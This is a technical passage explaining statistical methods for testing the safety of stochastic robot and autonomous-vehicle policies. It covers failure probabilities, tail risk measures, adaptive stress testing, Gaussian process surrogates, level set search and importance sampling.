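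A threshold search suits an engineer who has to decide where the robot may work. The search can leave out a dangerous scenario or include an acceptable one, and the tester has to decide which mistake is worse. Scenarios near the threshold are the hardest to classify. With a threshold of 10 per cent, 20 rollouts will usually be enough for a scenario that fails half the time, but one that fails 9 per cent of the time may take thousands. The resulting set also depends heavily on the threshold, and at 1 per cent it covers the entire table.

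Pires and colleagues point out that running the simulator once in each of many randomly drawn scenarios gives an unbiased estimate of overall risk, because each run draws its own Z. Uesato and colleagues consider an estimate good if it is within a chosen factor of the truth with high probability. With a factor of two, any estimate from 1.2 to 5 per cent would be good enough for the arm. But the estimate's accuracy also depends on w(x), so someone has to specify correctly how often cubes will start in the corner.

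Stanford AI Lab's three tasks do not include finding the worst scenario or every scenario above a threshold. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines the same three tasks for a setting in which the tester's chosen disturbances fully determine what happens. Every input then either fails or passes, so there is no highest p(x) to look for. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimating the failure probability achieves all three tasks, since the estimate comes from a map of where the failures lie. When outcomes vary, a good map of p(x) would likewise serve all four goals, while a single figure for R would serve only one.

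### Quantiles and tail averages

A cube that stops 1 mm short of the threshold and one that the arm never touches count equally towards a failure probability. *Tail measures* keep more information about how far rollouts fall short by describing the worst few per cent of margins. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) reviews several that robotics has borrowed from finance. It defines them for costs, where high values are bad, so the signs are reversed for margins. The 5 per cent *quantile*, or value-at-risk, is the margin below which the worst 5 per cent of rollouts fall. The *tail average*, or conditional value-at-risk, is the mean margin of those rollouts.

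Two more scenarios show how these measures differ. In C, the arm clears the threshold by 3 cm on 90 per cent of runs and falls 1 mm short on the rest. In D, it clears the threshold by 3 cm on 96 per cent of runs and misses the cube on the other 4 per cent.

| Scenario | Mean margin (cm) | Failure probability | 5% quantile (cm) | Average of worst 5% (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.6% | +0.17 | +0.09 |
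| B | 1.00 | 15.9% | −0.64 | −1.06 |
| C | 2.69 | 10% | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| D | 2.80 | 4% | +3.00 | −1.00 |

Judged by the quantile, D appears safe, because its failures all lie within the worst 4 per cent of runs. Judged by the tail average, D is much worse than C, although it fails less than half as often. That ranking is right if a complete miss is much worse than a near miss, as it would be if the margin measured how hard a car hits something. If all that matters is whether a cube ends up on the shelf, C is worse because it fails more often.

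The quantile is closely related to the threshold search, because a scenario whose 5 per cent quantile is above zero fails at most 5 per cent of the time. A positive tail average guarantees the same thing but is stricter than necessary. At the 1 per cent level, A has a quantile of +0.035 cm and a tail average of −0.033 cm, so a test on the tail average would reject A even though A fails only 0.6 per cent of the time. The choice of level also matters, because A would again rank as worse than B on any quantile above about the 27 per cent level.

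In *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022), Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues argue for tail measures on the grounds that systems often fail because they have too little margin to absorb modelling errors or changed conditions. They use the measures to pick the least risky of four neural networks that steer a car in CARLA. Scenario A supports their argument. If the real arm lifts every cube 0.3 cm less than the simulated one, A's failure probability rises from 0.6 to 15.9 per cent, while B's rises from 15.9 to 24.2 per cent. If it lifts them 0.5 cm less, A fails half the time and B fails 31 per cent of the time. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) states more generally that a small disturbance leaves the probability of success nearly unchanged only if few runs were already close to the boundary.

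Even so, p(x) is the better default for robot tests. It needs only verdicts, whereas a tail measure needs a margin whose negative values show how severe a failure is. The lifting margin does not show this for clean misses, since it gives them all the same −2 cm. Tail averages also use little of the data, since the worst 5 per cent of 100 rollouts is five rollouts. Where the margin is trustworthy and severity matters, a tester can report a tail measure alongside p(x).

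### Seeds and coarse descriptions

The definition of p(x) depends on which variables the tester includes in x. If x includes the random seed and the simulator always gives the same result for the same inputs, each combination of position and seed has only one outcome, so every failure probability is 0 or 1. *AL-SPCE* (Pires, Moustapha and colleagues, 2025) describes the same step for engineering simulators, where fixing the seed turns a random function of x into a deterministic one.

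The effect of making the seed part of the scenario depends on the goal. Overall risk is unchanged, provided the tester averages over seeds as well as positions, and finding a single failure still takes one failed rollout. But the search for the worst scenario becomes meaningless, because every failing combination of position and seed has a failure probability of 1 and is equally bad. For the same reason, the threshold search returns the same long list of failing combinations whatever the threshold. A surrogate also learns little from the seed, because even adjacent seeds such as 41 and 42 produce unrelated noise, so the result for one doesn't help predict the result for the other.

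A description can also be too coarse. Suppose x records only the cube's starting position, and one cube in 20 is greasy. The arm drops greasy cubes 40 per cent of the time and never drops clean ones. Every position then has a failure probability of 2 per cent, and a search for positions above 10 per cent finds nothing. If the tester adds grease to x, the failure probability becomes zero for clean cubes and 40 per cent for greasy ones, while the overall risk stays at 2 per cent. *JUCAL* (2026), which concerns uncertainty in classifiers, gives a similar example, in which a sale looks almost impossible until someone adds that the property is a Park Avenue penthouse. Adding detail reduces outcome noise on average but can increase it in particular cases.

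Zhao and colleagues distinguish a *logical* scenario, which gives a range for each setting, from a *concrete* one, which gives a single value. The p(x) of a logical scenario is an average over its range, so a figure of 10 per cent could mean that the policy fails occasionally throughout the range or always in one tenth of it. Every hardware scenario also covers a small range, because nobody can reset a real scene exactly. For example, *CLIFT* (2026) trains humanoid robots and evaluates them from fixed layouts, including ten for inserting a cup, but each written layout covers many slightly different physical ones.

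So p(x) depends on the policy, the description x and whatever varies within that description. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) makes this point about noise in general, which can become ignorance, or the reverse, when the modeller defines the problem differently. One sensible rule is to include a setting in x if someone could recognise or control it when the robot is in use. Under this rule, x includes grease and position but not the seed, because nobody can choose the noise that a deployed policy will draw.

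### Rollouts on a warming motor

Uesato and colleagues assume that each rollout draws its Z independently of everything that came before. This is often close to true in a simulator with fresh seeds, but on a real arm one rollout can change the conditions for the next. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the same command can have a different effect as gripper pads wear, a camera mount shifts or an actuator heats up.

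Suppose an arm fails 5 per cent of the time in a scenario when its motors are cold and 25 per cent when they are warm, and it spends half its operating time in each state, so p(x) is 15 per cent. With 100 independent rollouts, the standard error of the estimate would be 3.6 percentage points. If the tester instead runs all 100 in one session, with the motors cold or warm throughout, the standard error rises to 10.6 points, about the same as for 11 independent rollouts. Ten sessions of ten rollouts would reduce it to 4.7 points. The usual formula assumes independence and would give at most about 4.3 points even for the single session, so the tester would not notice the problem.

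Drift can also look like a difference between scenarios. If the tester finishes all the runs at the centre of the table before moving to the corner, the motor will be warmer for the corner runs. Randomising the order of the runs prevents this, though it does not make them independent. The tester can also let the motor cool between runs, or measure its temperature and add it to x. Each choice defines a different p(x). Randomising gives the failure probability for an arm in ordinary use, cooling gives it for a cold arm, and adding temperature to x gives it for an arm at a stated temperature.

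It is hard to say how large such effects are in practice. *AutoEval* (2025) ran one policy on 450 real attempts to open a drawer, in nine consecutive blocks of 50, and found that results in the first seven blocks stayed within its estimate of natural variation, 10 per cent or so. That is reassuring, but the test is not very sensitive. If a policy succeeds half the time, the success rate in a block of 50 has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points from chance alone, so a slow drift of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

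Some drift does not belong in p(x). *Physical AI* recommends repairing a loose camera mount instead of retraining the policy to compensate for it. If a scenario starts failing because the mount has slipped, the tester has found a fault in the machine and should discard the affected rollouts. Zhao and colleagues raise a similar concern about vehicles, whose failure rate may change with every software update, though they consider constant-rate models a useful approximation.

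### Adaptive stress testing

All four goals assume that the search cannot control Z, but in *adaptive stress testing* it does. The method starts from a fixed scenario and searches for the most likely sequence of random events that makes the system fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, explain that in many settings a failure is nearly always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the tested car's lane too late for any driver to avoid the crash. A search for any failure, or for the lowest margin, may return only such cases, so they look for the most likely failure instead.

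Write dₜ for the disturbance at step t, such as a gust of wind or an error in a sensor reading, and hₜ for the state of the simulation. The target is

$$\max_{d_0,\dots,d_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \Pr(d_t \mid h_t) \quad \text{subject to the rollout ending in failure}$$

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives the example of a car approaching a crosswalk at about 11 metres a second, starting 35 metres away, as a pedestrian sets out to cross. At each step, a reinforcement learning program chooses what would otherwise be left to chance: how the pedestrian moves and how wrong the car's sensors are. The simulator returns the likelihood of that choice and whether the car has hit the pedestrian. The program loses points for each unlikely choice, in proportion to the logarithm of its likelihood, and loses far more if the run ends without a collision.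 Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods, so the program learns above all to cause a collision, and then to make the events leading to it as likely as possible.

The program can also choose seeds instead of disturbances, which helps when the tester can't see the simulator's internal state. Lee and colleagues used this version on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft, and passed the near-collisions they found to its developers. The method needs a simulator whose randomness all comes from seeds or disturbances the tester can set. It can't control the timing of messages or the wear on a real gripper.

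The most likely failing sequence can come from a scenario that seldom fails. Suppose one scenario can fail in only one way, with a probability of 1 per cent, and another can fail in 1,000 ways, each with a probability of 0.02 per cent. Adaptive stress testing favours the first scenario, because its failure is 50 times more likely than any single failure in the second. But the second scenario's total probability of failure, p(x), is 20 per cent, against 1 per cent for the first.

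Koren and colleagues say that the most likely failure gives a bound on the likelihood of failures, since every other one is at most as likely. This bound applies to each failure sequence but not to their total probability, and the likelihood of one sequence gives almost no information about risk. If a rollout depends on 50 fair coin flips, every sequence has a probability of about one in a million billion, even if the policy fails every time. Lipkis and Agogino, in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, warn that readers can easily mistake such tiny numbers for evidence of extremely low risk. They also find that the method's best results tend to be minor variations on one failure. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) makes the same criticism of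 falsification methods generally.

Lipkis and Agogino address this by using the failing sequence as a starting point for estimating a probability. They alter the disturbance model to sample around that sequence, run many new rollouts, and weight each failure by how likely its disturbances were under the original model relative to the altered one. The weighted average estimates the probability of that whole kind of failure from the chosen starting scenario. This estimate tends to be too low, because the new rollouts may stay close to one kind of failure and miss the others.

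A tester with a fully seeded simulator could use the two targets in turn. A search on p(x) would find the corner of the table where the arm often drops the cube, and adaptive stress testing from a position in that corner would then find the most likely way for the arm to drop it.

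## Learning failure probabilities from pass and fail outcomes

Finding the corner of the table where the policy often fails requires an estimate of the failure probability p(x) at every cube position x, but each rollout gives only a pass or a fail. Running every position hundreds of times and counting the dropped cubes would give that estimate, but with only a few hundred rollouts in total, most positions will have one outcome or none. The tester therefore needs a model that pools outcomes from neighbouring positions.

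### Squashing a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process can't predict a probability directly, because its predictions can take any value and a probability must lie between 0 and 1. The usual remedy is to let the Gaussian process describe a hidden score g(x) and to pass the score through an S-shaped *squashing function*. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, is a common choice:

$$p(x) = \Phi\big(g(x)\big)$$

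A score of 0 corresponds to a failure probability of 50 per cent, a score of −1.28 to 10 per cent, and a score of −2.33 to 1 per cent. The earlier formulas for the mean and variance no longer hold exactly, because a verdict is not a score plus bell-curve noise. Software therefore approximates what the verdicts imply about g(x) with a bell curve of mean μ(x) and standard deviation s(x). The predicted chance that the next rollout fails is then

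$$\Pr(\text{next rollout fails}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)}{\sqrt{1+s^2(x)}}\right)$$

The kernel determines how far each verdict's influence spreads. Suppose that before any rollouts every value of p(x) from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which corresponds to a score with mean 0 and variance 1. With the 5 cm length-scale used earlier, a single dropped cube changes the predictions as follows:

| Distance from the dropped cube (cm) | Predicted failure probability |
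|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% |
| 1 | 66.3% |
| 5 | 59.8% |
| 15 | 50.2% |

Under a model that assumes the failure probability p(x) changes slowly with position, a rollout 1 cm away is almost as informative as a repeat at the same position. This saves many rollouts if the assumption holds. But if the arm fails only in a strip 3 mm wide, the model will predict failures across several centimetres and underestimate their probability inside the strip.

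A predicted failure probability of 50 per cent can reflect outcome noise, model uncertainty or both. In *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019) simulated a car approaching the end of a traffic jam on a bend. They varied the speeds of both vehicles and the width of the radar's beam, and fitted a squashed Gaussian process to whether the car crashed. The model gives intermediate probabilities near the boundary between crashing and stopping in time, especially where data are sparse. The simulation had no sensor noise or other randomness, so these probabilities reflect only model uncertainty. In a scenario whose outcome varies from run to run, 50 per cent may be the true failure rate.

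The hidden score lets us distinguish a failure probability known to be near 50 per cent from one that is very uncertain. When μ is 0, the predicted failure probability is 50 per cent for any s. If μ is 0 and s is 0.1, p(x) almost certainly lies between 42 and 58 per cent. If s is 3 instead, there is a 58 per cent chance that p(x) is below 5 per cent or above 95 per cent.

### How little one verdict tells

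If a scenario fails with probability p, the standard deviation of a single pass or fail outcome is √(p(1−p)). For a scenario that fails 10 per cent of the time, this is 0.3, three times the failure probability the tester wants to measure. Ten rollouts of that scenario will all pass about 35 per cent of the time.

A tester usually learns more from recording margins than from counting pass or fail verdicts. Scenarios A and B from the previous section fail 0.6 and 15.9 per cent of the time. If their margins follow bell curves, a tester who counts verdicts needs about five times as many rollouts in A, and about one and a half times as many in B, to estimate the failure probability as well as a tester who records margins. The gap grows as failures become rarer, because a narrow pass and a pass by 5 cm give the same verdict. Counting verdicts is safer when the margins don't follow the assumed curve,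 as with an arm that either lifts the cube cleanly or misses it.

### Finding where p(x) crosses a threshold

Statisticians call the threshold search from the previous section *level set estimation*. The surrogate gives the chance that a scenario is above a threshold θ:

$$\Pr\big(p(x) > \theta\big) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\gamma}{s(x)}\right), \qquad \gamma = \Phi^{-1}(\theta)$$

One obvious acquisition rule runs the scenario whose classification is most uncertain, meaning that its chance of being above the threshold is nearest to a half. Suppose θ is 10 per cent, so that γ is −1.28. A well-tested position with μ = −1.3 and s = 0.2 has a 46 per cent chance of being above the threshold, and an almost untested corner with μ = −0.5 and s = 1 has a 78 per cent chance. The rule chooses the well-tested position again, although its failure probability is already known to be close to 10 per cent.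 Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues (2025), in *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion*, identify this as a general fault of such rules, which can return to one borderline point indefinitely while ignoring the rest.

An older rule, the *straddle*, adds a bonus for uncertainty:

$$-|\mu(x)-\gamma| + 1.96\, s(x)$$

The well-tested position now scores 0.37 and the corner 1.18, so the search moves to the corner. Ishibashi and colleagues instead let the tester set a margin around the threshold within which either answer is acceptable. Their rule gives a point low priority once its value almost certainly lies inside that margin, and the search stops when the total remaining uncertainty across all candidates is small enough. The stopping guarantee assumes that the surrogate is correct. They developed the method for measurements with Gaussian noise, so a tester would have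 to adapt it to pass and fail outcomes.

Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022) work directly with yes-or-no outcomes in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*. They study perception, where the task is to find the faintest image or sound a person can detect. A person who guesses between two images is right half the time, so the researchers look for the stimuli that people identify correctly 75 per cent of the time. At that level, a single answer has a standard deviation of 0.43, almost as large as the full range of the probability of a correct answer (0.5 to 1).

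Their rules *look ahead*, scoring each candidate by how its result would change the model. For each candidate, the program calculates the chance of a yes and of a no, and how either answer would change the chance of being above the threshold at a large set of reference points. It then picks the candidate with the largest expected effect. This is difficult with yes-or-no data because the updated surrogate has no exact formula. Letham and colleagues showed that there is an exact formula for the updated chance of being above the threshold, so choosing a point takes about a second or less.

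They compared these global rules with local ones, which are based only on what a result would reveal about the candidate itself. With two settings to vary, all the rules beat *quasi-random* search, which spreads points evenly without using results, and the straddle was among the best. In harder problems with six or eight settings, local rules often did worse than quasi-random search. They kept selecting extreme combinations of settings, where the surrogate is most uncertain, because yes-or-no answers never reduced that uncertainty enough to shift the search elsewhere. In the six-setting problem, one local rule put 99 per cent of its points near an edge, compared with 47 per cent for quasi-random search. Two global rules did well throughout. None of these tests involved a robot, but *ROBOGATE*'s scenarios also have eight settings, and a robot tester who doesn't compare a rule with quasi-random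 search could easily miss the same problem.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

A policy that fails once in 100,000 rollouts produces too few failures to train a surrogate. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind instead used failures from earlier in training, when an agent that learns by trial and error fails often. Using records the training program had already saved, they trained a neural network to predict whether a rollout would end in failure. Its inputs were the scenario, how far training had progressed and, where relevant, the amount of random noise added to the agent's actions. Setting the progress to its final value and the noise to zero gives a prediction for the finished agent.

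The experiments tested two kinds of agent. One drove a simulated car around tracks described by 12 numbers and failed if the car hit a wall. The other had to keep a simulated humanoid standing from a given starting pose and failed if the humanoid's head dropped below 0.7 metres.

A searcher who knew p(x) would repeatedly run the x that maximises it, as the previous section explained. Uesato and colleagues instead drew 1,000 random tracks, or 10,000 random poses, ran the one with the highest predicted failure probability, and repeated this with fresh draws until the agent failed. They did not use the predictor's overall maximum because it might be hard to find and might lie where the true failure probability is low. The table gives the median for five separately trained agents, with the range in brackets.

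| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Expected episodes to first failure, random testing | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Expected episodes to first failure, with predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |
| Time, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time with predictor, including training it | about 6 minutes | about 76 minutes |

Training the humanoid took fewer than 300,000 episodes, and random testing for that many episodes would still have a 6 or 7 per cent chance of finding no failure. Rerunning the scenarios that had failed in training was a weaker alternative. It took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure on the humanoid and found none for one of the five agents, which had learned to handle every scenario it had failed before.

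When Uesato and colleagues relied more heavily on the predictor, using it to choose from ten times as many random scenarios, the median number of episodes needed to find a failure fell to 3 for driving and 11 for the humanoid.

An expected 33 episodes per failure means that the chosen poses failed in about 3 per cent of runs on average. Every pose might have failed in 3 per cent of its runs, or 3 per cent of the poses might have failed every time and the rest never. The episode count would be the same in both cases, so it shows that the search finds failures quickly but not whether it finds scenarios with a high p(x).

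### Later predictors trained on the same kind of data

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, also learned from the training record but replaced the random draws with a directed search. Their tool, Indago, starts from a scenario and changes the settings that most affect the predicted failure probability. On a parking task, a walking humanoid and a self-driving car, it found 50 per cent more failures than the method of Uesato and colleagues. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) adds to Indago a second objective that rewards scenarios that differ from one another.

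*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) learns from every step of every training episode, whereas earlier predictors learned only from each scenario and whether it passed or failed. It trains a *world model*, a network that predicts what the agent will do and what will happen next, and uses it to generate several episodes of a proposed scenario. The scenario's score is the average predicted failure across these episodes. On three tasks like Indago's, the best combinations of DreamTest with a search algorithm found 22 to 79 per cent more new failures than the best rival combinations with the same simulation budget.

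Each imagined episode uses fresh random draws for the course of events, which can represent outcome noise, and switches off a different random part of the network, which represents uncertainty about the model. The score averages over both, so a score of 0.5 could reflect noisy outcomes, an uncertain model, or both. A prediction of 50 per cent from a squashed Gaussian process is ambiguous in the same way.

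### Why overall risk calls for a square root

Finding one failure is easier than estimating overall risk, for which the tester must account for every kind of failure in proportion to how often it occurs. *Importance sampling* allows the tester to run dangerous scenarios more often than they come up in use and then correct for it. If the tester draws scenarios from a distribution q(x) instead of the distribution in use, w(x), the estimate from n rollouts is

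$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{w(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, c_i$$

where cᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The weight w/q is small for scenarios that the tester runs unusually often. The estimate is right on average for any q that gives every scenario that can fail some chance of selection, so the choice of q affects only the variance. For each rollout this is

$$\int \frac{w(x)^2\, p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx \; - \; R^2$$

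Uesato and colleagues prove that the variance is lowest when q is proportional to w(x)√p(x), rather than to w(x)p(x), which is proportional to how often each scenario fails. For example, if two scenarios are equally common, a safe one with p = 0.01 and a dangerous one with p = 0.25, then R is 0.13.

| Sampling rule | Rollouts spent on the safe scenario | Weight of a failure there | Variance per rollout |
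|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, as in use | 50% | 1 | 0.113 |
| In proportion to p | 3.8% | 13 | 0.113 |
| In proportion to √p | 16.7% | 3 | 0.073 |

Sampling in proportion to p is exactly as accurate as uniform sampling here, as it is whenever every scenario has some chance of failing. It rarely picks the safe scenario, so failures there are very rare in the sample, and each one counts 13 times. The square-root rule reaches the same accuracy with about 35 per cent fewer rollouts.

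The savings depend on how unevenly the risk is spread. For the arm with the bad corner, the square-root rule would save only about 13 per cent, because four fifths of the dropped cubes come from the rest of the table, where every position is equally risky.

The rule is useful because it needs only an approximate predictor of p(x). A tester who knew p(x) exactly could average it to get R and would not need to sample. Uesato and colleagues draw scenarios from the distribution in use, keep each with probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability, and run the ones they keep. Computing the weights takes many evaluations of the predictor but no extra rollouts.

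To estimate overall risk within a factor of three, with 95 per cent confidence, they needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for driving, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. These savings, roughly 15-fold and 34-fold, are far smaller than those for finding a first failure.

The estimates can also help choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those versions. With the predictor they could tell them apart, and the version they chose was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Later versions were not always safer than earlier ones, so taking the last would have been a poor strategy.

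Engineers had reached the square-root rule separately. *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models* (2017) applies it to the load on a wind turbine's blades, which varies with the simulated gusts.

### When weaker agents mislead

Learning from weaker agents works if they fail in the same scenarios as the finished agent, only more often. If an early version of the arm fails 20 times as often as the final one at every cube position, the predictor may overestimate every failure probability by the same factor. This doesn't harm the search or the risk estimate, because both depend only on the relative sizes of the probabilities.

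The method becomes unreliable if training removes the old failures and leaves or creates others. In the example of two equally common scenarios, suppose the predictor gives 0.25 for the safe one, where early agents struggled, and 0.0001 for the dangerous one, where they didn't. The square-root rule then assigns 98 per cent of rollouts to the safe scenario, and the variance per rollout rises to about 3.2, or 28 times that of uniform sampling. In about six out of ten tests of 100 rollouts, the dangerous scenario would produce no failures. The estimated risk in those tests would average about 0.5 per cent, when the true risk is 13 per cent. The estimate is still right on average across all tests, but only because the other tests overstate the risk, often severely.

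Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated risk can be too low if the predictor underestimates the failure probability in some scenarios. They expect it to overestimate instead, because it learned from weaker agents. As a safeguard, they suggest also running random tests and using the estimate from those tests if they find at least several failures, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

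The training record goes out of date faster for some tasks than for others. For the parking agent, Xu and colleagues reran 4,547 recorded scenarios with the finished agent. Of the recorded failures, 71 (about 60 per cent) became passes, while 20 passes became failures, so the failure rate fell from 2.6 to 1.4 per cent. Xu and colleagues attribute such changes to the agent's improvement, but that doesn't explain why 20 passes became failures. The finished agent may be worse in those scenarios, or their outcomes may vary between runs. Xu and colleagues count only new failures, because they also found that searches that start from recorded failures can simply replay them.

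### Simulators with random inputs but fixed outcomes

Much of the statistical literature on failure probabilities concerns cases where all the randomness is in x. An aircraft wing, for example, meets varying speeds and angles of airflow, but a simulator given one exact combination always returns the same result. This means p(x) is always 0 or 1, so p and √p are equal and sampling by either is the same. With perfect knowledge, the variance would be zero, whereas in the example with two flaky scenarios, a variance of 0.073 remains even when the tester knows both failure probabilities. According to *Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models* (Cao and Choe, 2018), statisticians have had the best sampling rule for fixed outcomes since the 1950s, but derived the one for varying outcomes only recently.

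Booth and Renganathan (2024), in *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*, rely on each input always giving the same outcome. They first use a surrogate to find the boundary between passing and failing, and stop when further runs barely change the estimated failure probability. They then draw very many random inputs, use the remaining simulator runs on those whose predicted outcomes are least certain, and rely on the surrogate for the others. For a wing section with seven varying inputs, they used 500 simulator runs of nearly 30 minutes each and 2.5 million surrogate predictions. Two separate attempts estimated the failure probability at 0.0337 and 0.0343 per cent. At that rate, 500 random runs would most likely contain no failures.

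Booth and Renganathan also tried importance sampling and found it too variable with only a few hundred runs. That result doesn't transfer directly to flaky policies, because their method depends on a single run determining whether a scenario passes or fails. With a flaky policy, a search that targets the scenarios with the most uncertain outcomes could keep returning to one with p(x) = 0.5 long after the tester had measured it. Booth and Renganathan say that noisy simulators need new methods, which would estimate p(x) and decide how often to repeat each run.

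### Bayesian Safety Validation

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues combine failure search and risk estimation in one procedure. Their surrogate is simpler than the squashed Gaussian process above. They convert each failure into a fixed high score and each pass into a fixed low one, fit an ordinary Gaussian process to the scores, and squash its predictions back into probabilities. On each turn of the loop they run three scenarios:

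- *Exploration* picks the scenario where the surrogate is most uncertain.
- *Boundary refinement* looks for scenarios with a predicted failure probability near 50 per cent.
- *Failure sampling* draws at random from the region where the surrogate predicts failure, favouring scenarios that are common in use.

Exploration and boundary refinement also favour common scenarios at first, but this preference fades as the search continues.

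Moss and colleagues applied the method to a neural network that detects runways from a landing aircraft's camera. They varied the aircraft's distance and angle of approach in a flight simulator. Of 999 runs, 571 ended in failure, whereas random testing would have produced about six. They estimated the overall risk of failure at 0.58 per cent.

On a simpler problem with two separate failure regions and fixed outcomes, exploration alone estimated the risk to within 4.4 per cent of its true value after 90 runs, and all three rules together came within 3.6 per cent. But only 4 per cent of the exploration runs failed, compared with 30 per cent when all three rules were used. Boundary refinement alone was off by 94 per cent, apparently because it tended to converge on one failure region and miss the other.

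For systems with fixed outcomes, the method estimates risk by counting a scenario as a failure if its predicted failure probability is at least 50 per cent, and as a pass otherwise. For the arm with the bad corner, where the true risk is 2.5 per cent, this would give 1 per cent if the corner's predicted failure probability were at least 50 per cent, and zero if it were lower. For systems with varying outcomes, Moss and colleagues therefore use the observed pass and fail outcomes, weighting them as in importance sampling and dividing by the sum of the weights.

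They tested this version on a simulated agent that must move along a line to a target with unreliable information about its position. In a case where the agent failed about 0.041 per cent of the time, 9 per cent of the runs the method chose failed, and its risk estimate varied less than that of random testing. The 0.041 per cent figure came from 100,000 random runs, which would contain only about 41 failures, so it is uncertain by about 16 per cent.

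The surrogate is still better suited to outcomes that don't vary from run to run. Its published formulas have no noise term, so the fitted curve passes through every observed outcome. If the arm drops the cube once at some position, the predicted failure probability there is near 100 per cent, even if the arm would lift the cube on the next 50 attempts. Boundary refinement targets a failure probability of 50 per cent, but a policy can be too dangerous to use even if its failure probability is below that everywhere. Failure sampling draws scenarios in proportion to predicted failure probability, not its square root. With enough runs, the weights can correct the risk estimate for a badly chosen sample, but they don't correct the map of p(x).

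## Modelling noise that differs between scenarios

A surrogate fitted to margins can often map p(x) with fewer rollouts than one fitted to verdicts, but only if it estimates both the mean and the noise accurately. The standard Gaussian process uses one noise variance, σ², for the whole table.

Outcomes tend to vary most near a physical limit. A millimetre's difference in the approach hardly changes the height of the lift when the cube is in the middle of the table, but at the edge of the arm's reach it can determine whether the fingers grip the cube's faces or slide off a corner. In CARLA tests by Chance and colleagues, positions similarly varied far more when cars collided than when they passed each other.

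### What a constant noise level gets wrong

Scenarios A and B from earlier, whose margins have standard deviations of 0.2 and 1.0 cm, show the problem. Suppose a tester runs both equally often and fits one noise level to all the results. Even if the surrogate gets both means exactly right, its noise variance will be the average of 0.04 and 1, which gives a standard deviation of 0.72 cm.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
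|---|---|---|
| True noise (cm) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Fitted noise (cm) | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| True failure probability | 0.6% | 15.9% |
| Predicted failure probability | 24.4% | 8.3% |

The surrogate ranks the two scenarios in the wrong order. It makes A look about 40 times as dangerous as it is, and B about half as dangerous. In *Variable Risk Control via Stochastic Optimization*, Kuindersma, Grupen and Barto show the same two errors on artificial data. A constant-noise Gaussian process overestimates the variance where the noise is low and underestimates it where the noise is high.

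The wrong noise level also affects the estimated means, because the noise level determines how much weight each rollout gets. If the mean margin has a standard deviation of 2 cm before any runs, one rollout of A reduces it to 0.20 cm and one rollout of B reduces it to 0.89 cm. The constant-noise surrogate gives 0.68 cm for both. It therefore treats real differences between positions near A as noise and fits chance results near B as if they were real. An acquisition rule that uses this uncertainty will assign too many rollouts to A and too few to B.

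### Estimating the noise from repeats

Statisticians call noise that differs between scenarios *heteroscedastic*. The model of a rollout changes only in that the noise variance now depends on x:

$$y = f(x) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2(x))$$

If the tester knew σ²(x), the rest would be easy. Suppose there are n different scenarios, with aᵢ rollouts of scenario i and an average margin of ȳᵢ. The earlier prediction formulas become

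$$\mu_n(x) = \mathbf{k}_n(x)^{\top}(K_n + D_n)^{-1}\bar{\mathbf{y}}$$

$$s_n^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_n(x)^{\top}(K_n + D_n)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_n(x)$$

where Dₙ is a diagonal matrix with entries σ²(xᵢ)/aᵢ. A noisy scenario gets less weight, and repeating it restores some of that weight. Binois, Gramacy and Ludkovski (2016), in *Practical heteroskedastic Gaussian process modeling for large simulation experiments*, prove that working with the averages gives exactly the same predictions as entering every rollout separately. This saves a great deal of computing, because the time needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its size. With 25 scenarios and 100 rollouts of each, the matrix has 25 rows instead of 2,500.

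In practice the tester has to estimate σ²(x). *Stochastic kriging*, which Ankenman, Nelson and Staum (2010) introduced in *Stochastic Kriging for Simulation Metamodeling*, does this by repeating every scenario. (Kriging is another name for prediction with a Gaussian process.) The estimate is the ordinary sample variance of the repeats:

$$\hat\sigma_i^2 = \frac{1}{a_i - 1}\sum_{j=1}^{a_i}(y_{ij} - \bar y_i)^2$$

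These variance estimates go into Dₙ, so the fitted curve no longer has to pass through the average at each scenario, as *A tutorial on kriging-based stochastic simulation optimization* (2025) illustrates. A second Gaussian process, fitted to the same estimates, predicts the noise in untested scenarios.

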